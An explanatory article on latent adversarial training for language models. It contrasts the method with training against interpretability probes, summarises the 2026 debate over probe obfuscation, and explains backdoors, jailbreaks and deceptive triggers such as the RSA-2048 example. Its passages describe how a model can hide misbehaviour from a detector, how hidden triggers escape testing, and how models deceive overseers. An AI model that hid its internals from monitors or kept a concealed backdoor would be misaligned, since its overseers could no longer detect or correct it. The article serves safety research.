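# Latent adversarial training as an alternative to training against a detector

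## Detectors, training losses and the worry about hidden features

Latent adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly large language models, behave well in situations their developers did not test. It disturbs the numbers the model computes internally rather than the input text. Researchers developed it for failures that are hard to find from outside, such as a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

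Latent adversarial training is relevant to a choice that developers of language models now face. Fairly simple tools can often detect signs of misbehaviour in a model's internals, such as signs that it is about to state something false. A developer can reserve such a tool for checking the finished model, or use it during training by penalising the model whenever the tool flags misbehaviour. Training against the tool targets the misbehaviour directly, but it may produce a model that still misbehaves in ways the tool no longer detects, so the developer could not rely on the tool to check the finished model.

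### What a detector reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers that the network computes in those layers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a typical model computes thousands of activations per token at every layer, and some of them encode the information that makes "Paris" the likely next word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. An early layer might add the information that "France" names a country, and a later layer can use it.

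A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. To build one for lying, they might collect a thousand honest answers and a thousand lies, record the activations, and fit a classifier that tells the two sets apart. Often a weighted sum of the activations is enough. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) places probing among the "concept-based" methods of interpretability (the study of what networks compute inside), in which researchers start from a high-level idea and look for it in the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) treat a probe's output as a degree of belief that the concept applies. They also note that a probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present in the activations. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the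 behaviour changes too.

Two kinds of failure come up often in this field: backdoors and jailbreaks. A backdoor, or trojan, is a misbehaviour that someone has planted in a model, along with a trigger that sets it off. For example, someone could tamper with training data so that a coding assistant writes a security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain string. The assistant works normally on every other prompt, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions placed inside a bedtime story.

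Developers usually address jailbreaks with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail, then train it to respond properly to those inputs. They would add the bedtime story prompt and many like it to the training set, each paired with a refusal. This covers only the inputs that the search finds, and it is unlikely to find a trigger made of twelve random characters.

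### Putting the detector into the loss

Training lowers a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model did. Gradient descent works out, for every weight in the network, which small change would bring the loss down, makes that change, and repeats. A detector-based loss adds the detector's reading to the usual term:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · s(h_θ(x))

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, and h_θ(x) is the model's activations on x. The function s is the probe's score, which is high when the probe detects misbehaviour, and λ sets how much the score counts. At λ = 0, the detector has no effect on training. With a very large λ, training will give up a lot of task performance to keep the score low.

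The same idea appears in reinforcement learning, where training raises a reward instead of lowering a loss, so the penalty is subtracted. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) wrote it as R̂(t) = R(t) − λ · S(t). R is the score that a reward model (a network that imitates human raters) gives to a text t, and S is a probe's measure of how sycophantic the text is, meaning how much it flatters the user's opinion. They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward, which therefore had more influence on the total. Then they had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest score. With more candidates, sycophancy rose when they used the original reward and fell when they used the penalised one.

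That is a mild test of a detector penalty. Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished texts, without updating the language model's weights, and their probe read the reward model's activations. The language model therefore had no chance to adapt to the probe. The worry about hidden features arises when the penalty changes the weights of the model that the probe reads.

The reason is that the penalty in the formula depends only on the activations. Suppose a model has two activations, the probe's score is the first of them, and the model represents "this answer is a lie" as (3, 0), which scores 3. Training can bring the score to 0 by stopping the lying, which changes the activations to (0, 0), or by leaving the lying in place and changing its representation to (0, 3). Both changes reduce the penalty by the same amount. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, so a feature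 can move to many places that a given probe does not measure.

When a model is trained against a detector, the loss falls equally whether the model stops misbehaving or keeps misbehaving in a way the detector no longer detects. Researchers call the second outcome obfuscation, and it can happen without any intent on the model's part.

Which change training produces depends a good deal on the task term. If lying doesn't improve the model's task performance, the model can stop lying without performing worse. If human raters prefer flattering answers, or if a program can pass its tests with hard-coded outputs, honest behaviour lowers task performance, and shifting a feature to where the probe can't detect it may lower performance less. How much honesty lowers performance matters a lot in the arguments that follow.

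### The dispute of February 2026

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the objection its name in 2025, when he called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train on a model's final output and never on how the model arrived at it, because developers need the tools that examine this process to detect when something is wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had made the point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and agrees with them completely about language models. He allows one exception, for interpretability so thorough that no bad thought could go undetected, but thinks this is unlikely to work.

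The defence in Byrnes's title is for a different kind of system, modelled on the brain, that keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts. A detector reads the beliefs, but its signal updates only the desires, so training puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable. In a correction a few days later, Byrnes added that even with this design, the reward would make the system repeat a deception if it happened to hit on one that the detector missed.

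The argument intensified because of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *themanxloiner's shortform* (2026), one critic described Goodfire's entire business as using interpretability to detect misalignment and then training models against what it detects. He expected this to make interpretability harder overall.

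The critics mainly want to keep interpretability as a held-out test. Machine-learning researchers set aside some data and never train on it, because a good score on training data may mean only that the model has fitted that data. The critics want to treat probes and similar tools the same way. A commenter replying to Neel Nanda argued that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning, and behind that its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad readings vanish, the commenter said, they have nothing further back to check, and the obvious possibility is that the activations are now obfuscated.

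Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, set out the company's position in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He accepts much of the objection, writing that naively training a probe for an unwanted behaviour and then using gradients through it to suppress that behaviour teaches the model to fool the probe. He claims that other methods avoid this problem because they do not work against what the model learns from the training data.

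McGrath's example is a text in which the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on it improves the model's arithmetic but also makes the model talk like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the update from that text into labelled parts, such as mathematics, pirate speech and stray habits like opening a sentence with "So", and wants developers to choose which parts the model learns. McGrath says that deleting the pirate part from each update does not work, because training on the data still pushes the model towards pirate speech and it learns another way to represent it. He says other algorithms can select the parts, and groups Goodfire's approach under the motto "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients).

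McGrath's evidence is Prasad and colleagues' published work on false statements. A probe supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, but it runs on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations cannot affect the score. The frozen copy does not stop the trained model from learning to write inaccurate text that the probe scores highly. McGrath reports that the arrangement held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model afterwards. Prasad and colleagues are more cautious and say it is plausible that further optimisation would change the result.

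McGrath acknowledges a real tension over the held-out test and proposes dividing the tools into two groups. Developers would use tools that need little compute during training and reserve slower, more powerful ones for a thorough examination before release. The second group would include activation oracles, which are models that answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. He says that this remains hypothetical, and that tools based on the same assumptions about how networks store information might fail together. This possibility seems to be the plan's weak point, since the reserved tools are only useful as a test if training has not made them unreliable too.

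In the LessWrong thread he went further, saying he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only if somebody found a strong solution to this problem. The critic welcomed that as a substantial update and agreed that research on the split would be valuable, but doubted that a company with Goodfire's commercial interests was the right one to do it. Another comment in the thread raised a disagreement that the concession does not settle. In his essay, McGrath complains that developers today train a model, evaluate it, adjust and try again, and he proposes replacing this guesswork with steering during training. The critic considers that loop one of the best assurances anyone has that nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good.

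Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends something narrower than Goodfire's programme. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he says he does not know whether using internals in training would do more good than harm in frontier models, and that researchers should find out. He argues that some things developers want are easier to specify through internals than through behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that someone was watching. He also thinks critics hold internals to a standard they do not apply elsewhere. All training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want, and he sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations.

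Nanda separates several practices that the label covers. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and compute gradients through the probe, which in his words gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it". The developer can instead put the score into a reinforcement-learning reward, with no gradient passing through the probe. A third option is to alter the activations during training, for example by adding a vector or removing a direction that represents an unwanted concept. Any of these can also involve retraining the tool as the model changes, say every 100 steps, which worries Nanda more than using a frozen probe. After training against a frozen probe, one can probably fit a new probe to the finished model, but repeated retraining is more likely to produce a model that no probe can read.

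Nanda's post argues that training on internals might work when the model can do well on the task by behaving as the developer wants, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. Defeating the intervention then only has to be harder than behaving well, which Nanda calls a much lower bar. The intervention has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on the task.

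Nanda accepts that the held-out test is the strongest argument against him, but he questions how good the test currently is. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the use of interpretability in companies' published safety assessments as still experimental. He told commenters who pressed him that "internals" covers many tools, and that breaking a linear probe might leave a non-linear one or an activation oracle intact. One commenter replied that companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, so in practice the burden of proof falls on the people who are worried. Nanda did not fully answer this objection. He thought outside researchers could easily run that check, which may be true, but a company might not wait for the result.

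The two sides are closer than the slogan suggests. Byrnes, McGrath and Nanda all expect the crude version, in which gradients pass directly through a probe, to damage the probe. They disagree about whether gentler versions would also damage it, and whether other tools would still work when one fails. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* appeared in July 2026, after Goodfire had announced a training platform that uses the same kind of probe reward. The post rejects a blanket ban and asks developers to reserve some measures for validation that are uncorrelated with whatever they train on. This rule is sensible but hard to apply because, as the post says, two measures can be correlated either because optimising against one degrades both or because both miss the same misbehaviour, and a developer would have to rule out each possibility.

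### A method without a detector

Latent adversarial training uses a model's internals without a detector. During training, an algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, then adjusts the weights until the model behaves well with that change in place. For example, a chat model that normally refuses to write malware might comply once its activations are pushed far enough, and training would then teach it to refuse under the same push. Of the practices on Nanda's list, this comes closest to altering activations during training. The loss depends on the model's outputs, so moving a feature where a probe can't detect it doesn't by itself lower the loss, though training may still move features as a side effect. The developer also doesn't need to know which input would cause the failure, which is why the method is hoped to work on backdoors whose triggers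 nobody has found. But the states the algorithm reaches may not resemble those a real trigger produces. The method is a real alternative to a detector-based loss only if it avoids rewarding concealment and works on failures for which the trainers had no example of the input that causes them.

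## How latent adversarial training works

In latent adversarial training, the search for a disturbance and the updates to the weights work against each other. Researchers call the search the adversary, although it is a calculation inside the training loop, not an outside attacker.

The technique came to language models from image classifiers, where researchers mostly used it to make models resist small changes to pixels. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied it to failures that developers have not found. They used an untargeted version, in which the disturbance pushes the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version that pushes the model towards a particular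 bad answer.

### Splitting the model in two

The trainer first picks a layer, for example the fourth of 32. The part of the network up to that layer is a function f, which turns an input x into activations f(x). The rest is a function g, which turns those activations into an output, so the whole model computes g(f(x)). In a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token. A probe at the same layer would read f(x), which was written as h_θ(x) in the detector-based loss. Latent adversarial training instead adds a vector δ to f(x), so the model computes g(f(x) + δ).

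Ordinary adversarial training changes the input, so the model computes g(f(x + δ)). Gradients guide the search for δ through small steps, which works for images because pixel values can change slightly. It does not work directly for text because there are no intermediate tokens between, say, "cat" and "dog". The usual workaround is embedding-space adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the network. Casper and colleagues use it as their baseline for text.

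The method searches a network's later activations rather than its input because those activations are more abstract and more compressed. Any string that triggers a backdoor has to produce the bad behaviour through the activations, so a search among them might set off the same behaviour without finding the string. Casper and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They also count it as an advantage that many of the activation patterns the search can reach do not correspond to any real input, since developers' tests with real inputs always leave gaps.

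The perturbations stand in for inputs that the developer failed to think of. They aren't meant to defend against someone who can edit the model's activations, which users of a deployed chatbot normally can't do. Suppose x is an ordinary prompt, x′ is the same prompt with a trigger in place of some harmless words, and the trigger moves the activations from f(x) to f(x′). If the distance between them is at most ε, and g gives good outputs at every point within ε of f(x), then the model behaves well on x′ even though nobody has ever seen it. But a trigger may move the activations further than ε, and training only corrects the model at the points the search visits, so g may still give bad outputs at other points within ε.

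### The untargeted objective

Casper and colleagues write the untargeted method as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ Σ_i max_δᵢ L(g_θ₂(f_θ₁(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), subject to ‖δ_i‖_p ≤ ε

The index i runs over the training examples, each of which has an input x_i and a desired output y_i. The weights of the two halves of the model are θ₁ and θ₂, and together they make up θ. The loss L is high when the model gives y_i a low probability. Each example has its own perturbation δ_i. The double bars denote its size, usually the L2 norm (p = 2), which is ordinary length, or the square root of the sum of the squared components. The radius ε is the largest size that the trainer allows.

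For each example, the inner step of the expression looks for the perturbation within the radius that raises the loss most. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss with those perturbations in place. The expression differs from the standard formula for adversarial training only in where δ is added.

For the inner step, researchers use projected gradient descent (PGD). It holds the weights fixed, computes which small change to δ would raise the loss, and makes that change. If δ is then longer than the radius, PGD shrinks it to that length. With a radius of 2.5, for example, a perturbation of (4, 3) has length 5, so PGD halves it to (2, 1.5). PGD then repeats these steps. The result is usually a strong perturbation, but it isn't guaranteed to be the worst one inside the radius.

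### The targeted objectives

If the desired answer is a refusal, the untargeted search can raise the loss just as well by making the model produce gibberish as by making it comply. Training against perturbations that cause gibberish makes the model more stable in general, but it may do little to reduce the compliance the developer is worried about.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore give the search a specific bad output to aim for, which they write as ỹ_i. The search and the model now have separate objectives:

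search: min_δᵢ L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ_i), ỹ_i)

model: min_θ Σ_i L(g_θ(f_θ(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

The search and the weight updates minimise different losses. The search lowers the loss on the bad output, which makes that output more likely, and the weight updates lower the loss on the good output. The same limit on the size of δ_i applies.

In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues add a second term to each objective. They write the "toward" term as the negative logarithm of a completion's probability, so it falls as the completion becomes more likely. The "away" term falls as the other completion becomes less likely:

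L_attack = −log P(ỹ | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(y | f(x) + δ))

L_defence = −log P(y | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(ỹ | f(x) + δ))

The second line is the first with the good and bad completions swapped.

Other training methods can supply the losses too. For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of answers where one is better than the other:

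L_defence = −log σ(β log[P(y | f(x) + δ) / P₀(y | x)] − β log[P(ỹ | f(x) + δ) / P₀(ỹ | x)])

P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, which runs without perturbation. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is low when training has raised the good answer's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than the bad answer's. The search again uses this formula with the answers swapped. When the aim is to make a model forget a text, the search has only a toward term, which makes the text more likely, and the model learns to make the text unlikely despite the perturbation.

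Sheshadri and colleagues also compared the two versions on Llama-3-8B, where the untargeted search only tried to stop the model from refusing. It damaged general performance less than the targeted search did, and against most jailbreaks it protected the model about as well or slightly worse. It did much worse against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to find a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply. Both attacks push quite directly for a compliant answer, which would explain why training against compliance helps, though the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

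### One iteration, step by step

A configuration from 2026 makes the procedure concrete. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained four chat models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters this way, as a baseline for a defence of their own. They combine the objectives into one expression:

min_θ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ < 6.0

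The search makes the good completion unlikely and the bad one likely, and the weight updates do the opposite.

Each training example has a prompt, a good completion and a bad completion. The prompt might ask for a program that secretly records what someone types. The good completion is a refusal, and the bad completion starts writing the program. Sheshadri and colleagues built a dataset of this kind entirely with language models. Mistral-7B wrote the harmful requests, Zephyr-7B, a model tuned to be helpful, wrote the compliant answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals. The bad completions are therefore examples of misbehaviour in general and need not come from the model being trained.

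The search for perturbations runs first, with the model's weights fixed. Assogba and colleagues perturb the model at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. A perturbation at layer 8 passes through layers 9 to 16 before the next one is added, so the effects build up. PGD adjusts all the perturbations together, taking 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the two completions are the single words "No" and "Sure", and that the model initially gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04. In the toward-and-away form, the attack loss is −log 0.04 − log 0.05, or about 6.2. After 16 steps, the perturbation might have changed the probabilities to 0.15 for "No" and 0.80 for "Sure", which lowers the attack loss to about 0.4. The model now complies with the same prompt without anyone having written a jailbreak.

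Next, training freezes the perturbation and updates the weights. At the perturbed activations, the defence loss is −log 0.15 − log 0.20, or about 3.5, and gradient descent lowers it by making "No" likely again and "Sure" unlikely. Assogba and colleagues make four weight updates for each search. They train LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to each large weight matrix, and leave the original weights fixed. The perturbation was built to defeat the old weights, so it becomes less effective as the weights change, and the next iteration searches for a new one.

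If training stopped there, the model would see only harmful requests with refusals as the right answer, and it could do well by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues prevent this by adding a loss on harmless prompts, always without a perturbation. For Llama 2, they used ordinary fine-tuning on good answers to those prompts. For Llama 3, they instead penalized the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model's predictions and the new model's. They generally got better results with the KL penalty. They guess that fine-tuning teaches a capable model to imitate answers that are worse than its own, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions close to the original model's.

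### What an iteration costs

Researchers usually measure training compute by counting forward passes, which produce the network's output, and backward passes, which calculate the gradients. Each PGD step needs one of each, so the search in Assogba and colleagues' configuration takes 16 forward and 16 backward passes. The four weight updates add four of each, for a total of 40 passes. Four ordinary fine-tuning updates on the same batch would take 8, so the method uses about five times as much compute. If the good and bad completions go through the model separately, both totals double and the ratio stays the same. The loss on harmless prompts adds a forward and a backward pass per update, and the KL version also needs a forward pass through the original model.

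Duddu and He (2026) used the same ratio with smaller numbers in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They wanted models that answer questions about a confidential document without repeating its names, places and dates. They took 8 PGD steps and then 2 weight updates, which requires 20 passes instead of the 4 needed for the weight updates alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their main jailbreak defence, which also includes embedding-space adversarial training, uses nine times as much compute as plain refusal training. That is still a tiny fraction of the compute needed to search for adversarial text during training. Each of their runs with latent perturbations took less than 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU, although all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

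### Where to perturb, and how far

Casper and colleagues perturb a single layer, which they chose by trying several. In transformers a fairly early one worked best: layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. They ran the full sweep of layers in the text classifier, scaling the perturbation radius to the typical size of each layer's activations for a fair comparison, and most early layers did reasonably well. Early layers are not best in every network, and in their image classifier they perturbed activations close to the output. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, which a transformer uses to move information between token positions, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) kept the fourth layer for its experiments on Llama 2.

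Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one. They settled on four evenly spaced layers, a choice they describe as a heuristic. For jailbreaks, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own radius, which limits the size of the perturbation there, so the search can't concentrate the whole perturbation in whichever layer is easiest to exploit.

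The advice to use early layers does not apply to every setup. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), which applies a latent adversary to Qwen3-8B, reports the largest reductions in successful attacks from perturbing layers 8 to 16, and much smaller ones from perturbing the embeddings or the last layers. The proposed explanation is that the middle layers represent more than the surface features of words but do not yet determine the output. Perturbing several layers at once took fewer steps to reach a given level of protection than perturbing any single layer. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' preference for several layers, but it does not provide a rule for choosing a single layer.

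The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Assogba and colleagues use layers 8, 16 and 24 in all four of their models. Layer 24 is three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, but only a little past halfway through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Duddu and He instead choose layers by relative depth, at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the way through each model. Using relative depth seems the more sensible way to reuse one configuration across models, though neither group compared the two methods.

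In targeted training, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the prompt's token positions. The search for a perturbation uses the bad completion, while the weight updates use the good one, and the two completions have different words and often different lengths. A perturbation on the fifth word of the bad completion would have no counterpart in the good one. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a perturbation there carries over.

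The radius keeps the search close to activations that the model produces. Without this limit, the search could always find a point where the model fails, and training would adjust the weights to handle states that never occur in use. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest activation values across all neurons in the current batch. If the batch runs from −4 to 9, the search can't push any activation to 15, even if the perturbation is within the radius.

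Another problem with a plain L2 radius is that it treats all activations alike. If one neuron normally varies by 0.1 and another by 10, a change of 1 is very large for the first and small for the second. Casper and colleagues tested a normalised distance that multiplies each component of the perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation in the batch, which allows larger changes where activations vary more. They found no clear difference in the results.

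Sheshadri and colleagues tried something similar when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. They measured distance along the directions in which activations on the original text and on a generic rewrite of it varied most. The model forgot less but also lost less of its general ability. They also trained low-rank adapters in that experiment, so the change in distance may not explain the whole difference. The plain radius remains the usual choice, mostly because nobody has shown that a more careful one is worth the extra effort.

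### Difficulties with tuning

Casper and colleagues found latent adversarial training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and said it took more configuration to get strong results. It was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the perturbation radius or even to interpret it. For example, the two configurations from 2026 use radii of 6.0 and 2.0, but the larger radius does not necessarily mean a stronger perturbation, because activations differ in scale between models and between layers.

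Sheshadri and colleagues describe the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation as influential choices, and they ran a sweep to pick the radius in every experiment. They also had trouble keeping training stable, and found that the key steps were mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and handling NaNs ("not a number" values, which appear when a calculation fails and can ruin the weights if an update uses them). The away term could cause such a failure, because it takes the logarithm of zero if the search makes the bad completion so likely that the computer rounds its probability to 1. Training was also unstable when they combined latent perturbations with R2D2, a method that trains on adversarial text, and they left the combination for later work.

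The form of the away term also matters. In Assogba and colleagues' combined expression, the part for the bad completion is log P(ỹ) when L is the usual negative log-probability. This falls without limit as P(ỹ) approaches zero, so the expression keeps rewarding the model for making an already unlikely answer even less likely. The form −log(1 − P(ỹ)) instead levels off at zero, so the model gains little from lowering P(ỹ) further. Duddu and He use that form and also drop any token from the away term once its log-probability is under −5, a probability of about 0.7%. They give the toward, away and fine-tuning terms equal weight and the KL term half as much, and they chose their settings through an extensive grid search.

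*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* concludes that the exact radius does not matter much within the useful range. On Qwen3-8B, attacks succeeded less often as the radius grew, with little further improvement beyond 1. This is somewhat reassuring if the only goal is to block attacks. But too large a perturbation can also damage ordinary performance, which attack success rates don't measure.

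There is also evidence that settings that suit one model can badly damage another. Assogba and colleagues describe a single configuration for all four models. It lowered a combined score for knowledge, fluency and instruction-following by less than 2 points in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by 48 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Poor settings can even make a planted backdoor stronger, as Casper and colleagues found in some runs.

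### What the trainer has to know

Targeted latent adversarial training needs examples of the bad output but not of the input that causes it. In Duddu and He's application, software marks the names and dates in a document that the model must not repeat. They don't know what question a user will ask to extract this information, but the search can produce the leak without that question.

The examples of bad output don't have to match the unwanted behavior closely. For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of harmful text, because the developer in their scenario has only a vague idea of what the backdoor does. But the developer does need some idea of the behavior. If a backdoor made a model give subtly wrong medical doses, a collection of insults and bomb recipes might not help the search find it.

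Untargeted training needs only ordinary examples of good behaviour, such as the 10,000 desirable texts on which Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat. It doesn't need examples of the bad output or the input that causes it, so it is better suited to failures that nobody has imagined. However, the search may focus on failures that don't matter.

Tuning relies on some of the knowledge about failures that the training objectives don't need. Casper and colleagues chose their layers by looking for good results on both clean data and robustness tests. For their text classifier, they compared layers using the same kind of human-written attacks as in the main experiment, so the choice of layer depended on those attacks even though the model wasn't trained on them. A developer facing a truly unknown failure has no such test and would have to choose the layer and the radius using known failures,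 hoping the same settings work for the unknown one.

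## Does the method reward hiding? The argument from gradients

Latent adversarial training began as a response to models that misbehave only on inputs no tester can produce. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, takes an example from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose two prime factors nobody had found when Hubinger wrote. A deceptive model could behave well until it reads those factors in its input, and misbehave from then on. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but no tester can write an input that contains them, so ordinary adversarial training would never expose the model. The trigger could still turn up once the model is in use, because someone may publish the factors. Hubinger adds that a model could use the date as a simpler sign that training is over.

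### From described inputs to changed activations

Christiano's proposal, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without constructing it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and reports two conditions that Christiano set. First, it must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. Second, if the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily. "Unacceptably" has a narrow meaning here, since honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

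The conditions keep the adversary from having too much freedom or too little. If it could use the description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", every model would fail by definition and training could not fix anything. But an adversary that had to write out complete inputs would again be unable to supply the factors of RSA-2048.

Nobody can run a model on a description, so Hubinger has an overseer, such as a person who can consult the model, estimate how likely it would be to misbehave. Training penalises the model according to this estimate, which works like a detector's score. A model can lower it either by behaving acceptably or by misleading the overseer. Hubinger concludes that the scheme depends on models being transparent enough for the overseer to tell the difference.

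Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a version that doesn't need this estimate. He calls the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. The two take turns as in later methods, except that the Surgeon has access to the Agent's input and output as well as its activations. The loss depends on what the Agent does after the Surgeon changes its activations, so nobody has to predict that behavior.

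In the RSA-2048 example, the Agent must have an internal signal that the factors are present. The Surgeon only has to find that signal and turn it on, so it does not need the factors themselves. Jermyn compares this to an intrusive thought. The Surgeon can put a harmful idea into the Agent's activations on a harmless input, and training teaches the Agent not to act on it. One commenter, Zeyu Qin, doubted that finding the right internal change is any easier than finding a bad input. For text, gradients make the search easier, but only if the search can reach the change that turns on the signal.

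Jermyn's main concern was that a Surgeon without limits would always succeed. If the aim is a model that never writes "kill", the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations straight towards that word. He therefore wanted to keep it away from the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limit the size of each change. He also wanted the Surgeon to be simple, like a fuzzer (a program that feeds software semi-random inputs to make it crash), because a complicated learned Surgeon might have goals of its own and train the Agent to serve them. Projected gradient descent is easily simple enough. Current methods keep a size limit but generally drop the 10% rule and let the search change every activation a little.

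### What each loss rewards

Extending the earlier example of a model with two activations shows how this differs from training against a probe. The numbers in this example and in the later examples of a switch are invented for illustration.

Suppose the signal for "this answer is a lie" has length 3 and is at an angle θ to the first activation's axis, so the two activations are (3 cos θ, 3 sin θ). Later layers weight these activations by (cos θ, sin θ) and add them. The sum is 3 at every angle, so changing θ doesn't change how often the model lies.

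A probe that reads only the first activation gives a score of 3 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the signal and the probe's direction. At 30 degrees, the score is about 2.6 and falls by about 0.026 per degree as the angle grows, so gradient descent on the penalty turns the signal away from the probe. By 90 degrees the score is zero, and the model lies as much as before. At 0 degrees the slope is zero, but a fitted probe is unlikely to line up exactly with the signal.

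If a perturbation of length at most 2 replaces the penalty, it can change what the later layers receive by at most 2 times the length of their weights. That length is √(cos²θ + sin²θ), which is always 1. The largest possible change is therefore 2 at every angle, so turning the signal does not lower the loss. The search for the perturbation also restarts against the current weights at each iteration, so it doesn't keep pushing in a direction that the signal has left.

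Making later layers less sensitive to the signal does lower the loss. If their weights shrink to half the length, the worst push falls from 2 to 1. Training therefore weakens the connection between the internal signal and the bad behaviour, which is what the developer wants. This is the strongest part of the case for the method.

The argument assumes that the perturbation can reach the signal wherever it moves. The normalised distance that Casper and colleagues tried allows smaller changes to neurons that normally vary little, so moving a signal to one of those neurons could put it out of reach. If the model recognises a trigger only after the last perturbed layer, the search has to find earlier activations that make the later layers recognise it, which may be much harder than changing the recognition signal directly. Jermyn accepted a similar gap at the end of the network and hoped that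 interpretability tools could check the few layers the Surgeon couldn't perturb.

### A switch outside the radius

A perturbation that can point in any direction still doesn't help if it is too small. Suppose a backdoor fires when v × h − b is positive, where h is an activation that carries the trigger signal, v is the weight later layers give it, and b is a threshold. Initially, v is 2 and b is 3. On a clean prompt h is 0, so the result is −3 and the backdoor stays off. The trigger raises h to 4, so the result is 8 − 3 = 5 and the backdoor fires.

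Training uses only clean prompts, with a perturbation radius of 2. The search can raise h from 0 to 2, which gives 4 − 3 = +1. The backdoor fires without its trigger, so training can correct it. What happens next depends on how far training changes the weights:

| State of the switch | Weight v | h with trigger | Worst case on a clean prompt | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | +1 | +5 |
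| Weight halved | 1 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Weight reduced to a quarter | 0.5 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Weight halved, signal doubled | 1 | 8 | −1 | +5 |

When v is 1, the real trigger still fires the backdoor, but no perturbation within the radius can. Any weight between 0.75 and 1.5 leaves a working backdoor that the search cannot find. When v is 0.5, the backdoor is gone. Raising the threshold can also hide the backdoor. If v stays at 2 and b rises to 5, the worst perturbation of a clean prompt gives −1, while the trigger gives +3.

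A radius of 4 or more would close this gap, but trainers don't know how far an unseen trigger moves the activations, and too large a radius can damage ordinary performance.

Training can continue after the search fails, though. With a common smooth loss, log(1 + e^(2v − 3)), the slope that pushes v down is about 1.46 when v is 2, 0.54 when v is 1, and 0.24 when v is 0.5. The slope shrinks but stays positive, so longer training should remove this backdoor if nothing opposes it. The backdoor could survive if training ends early or something else pushes v back up. The loss on harmless prompts could do that if the model also needs the same weight for ordinary tasks.

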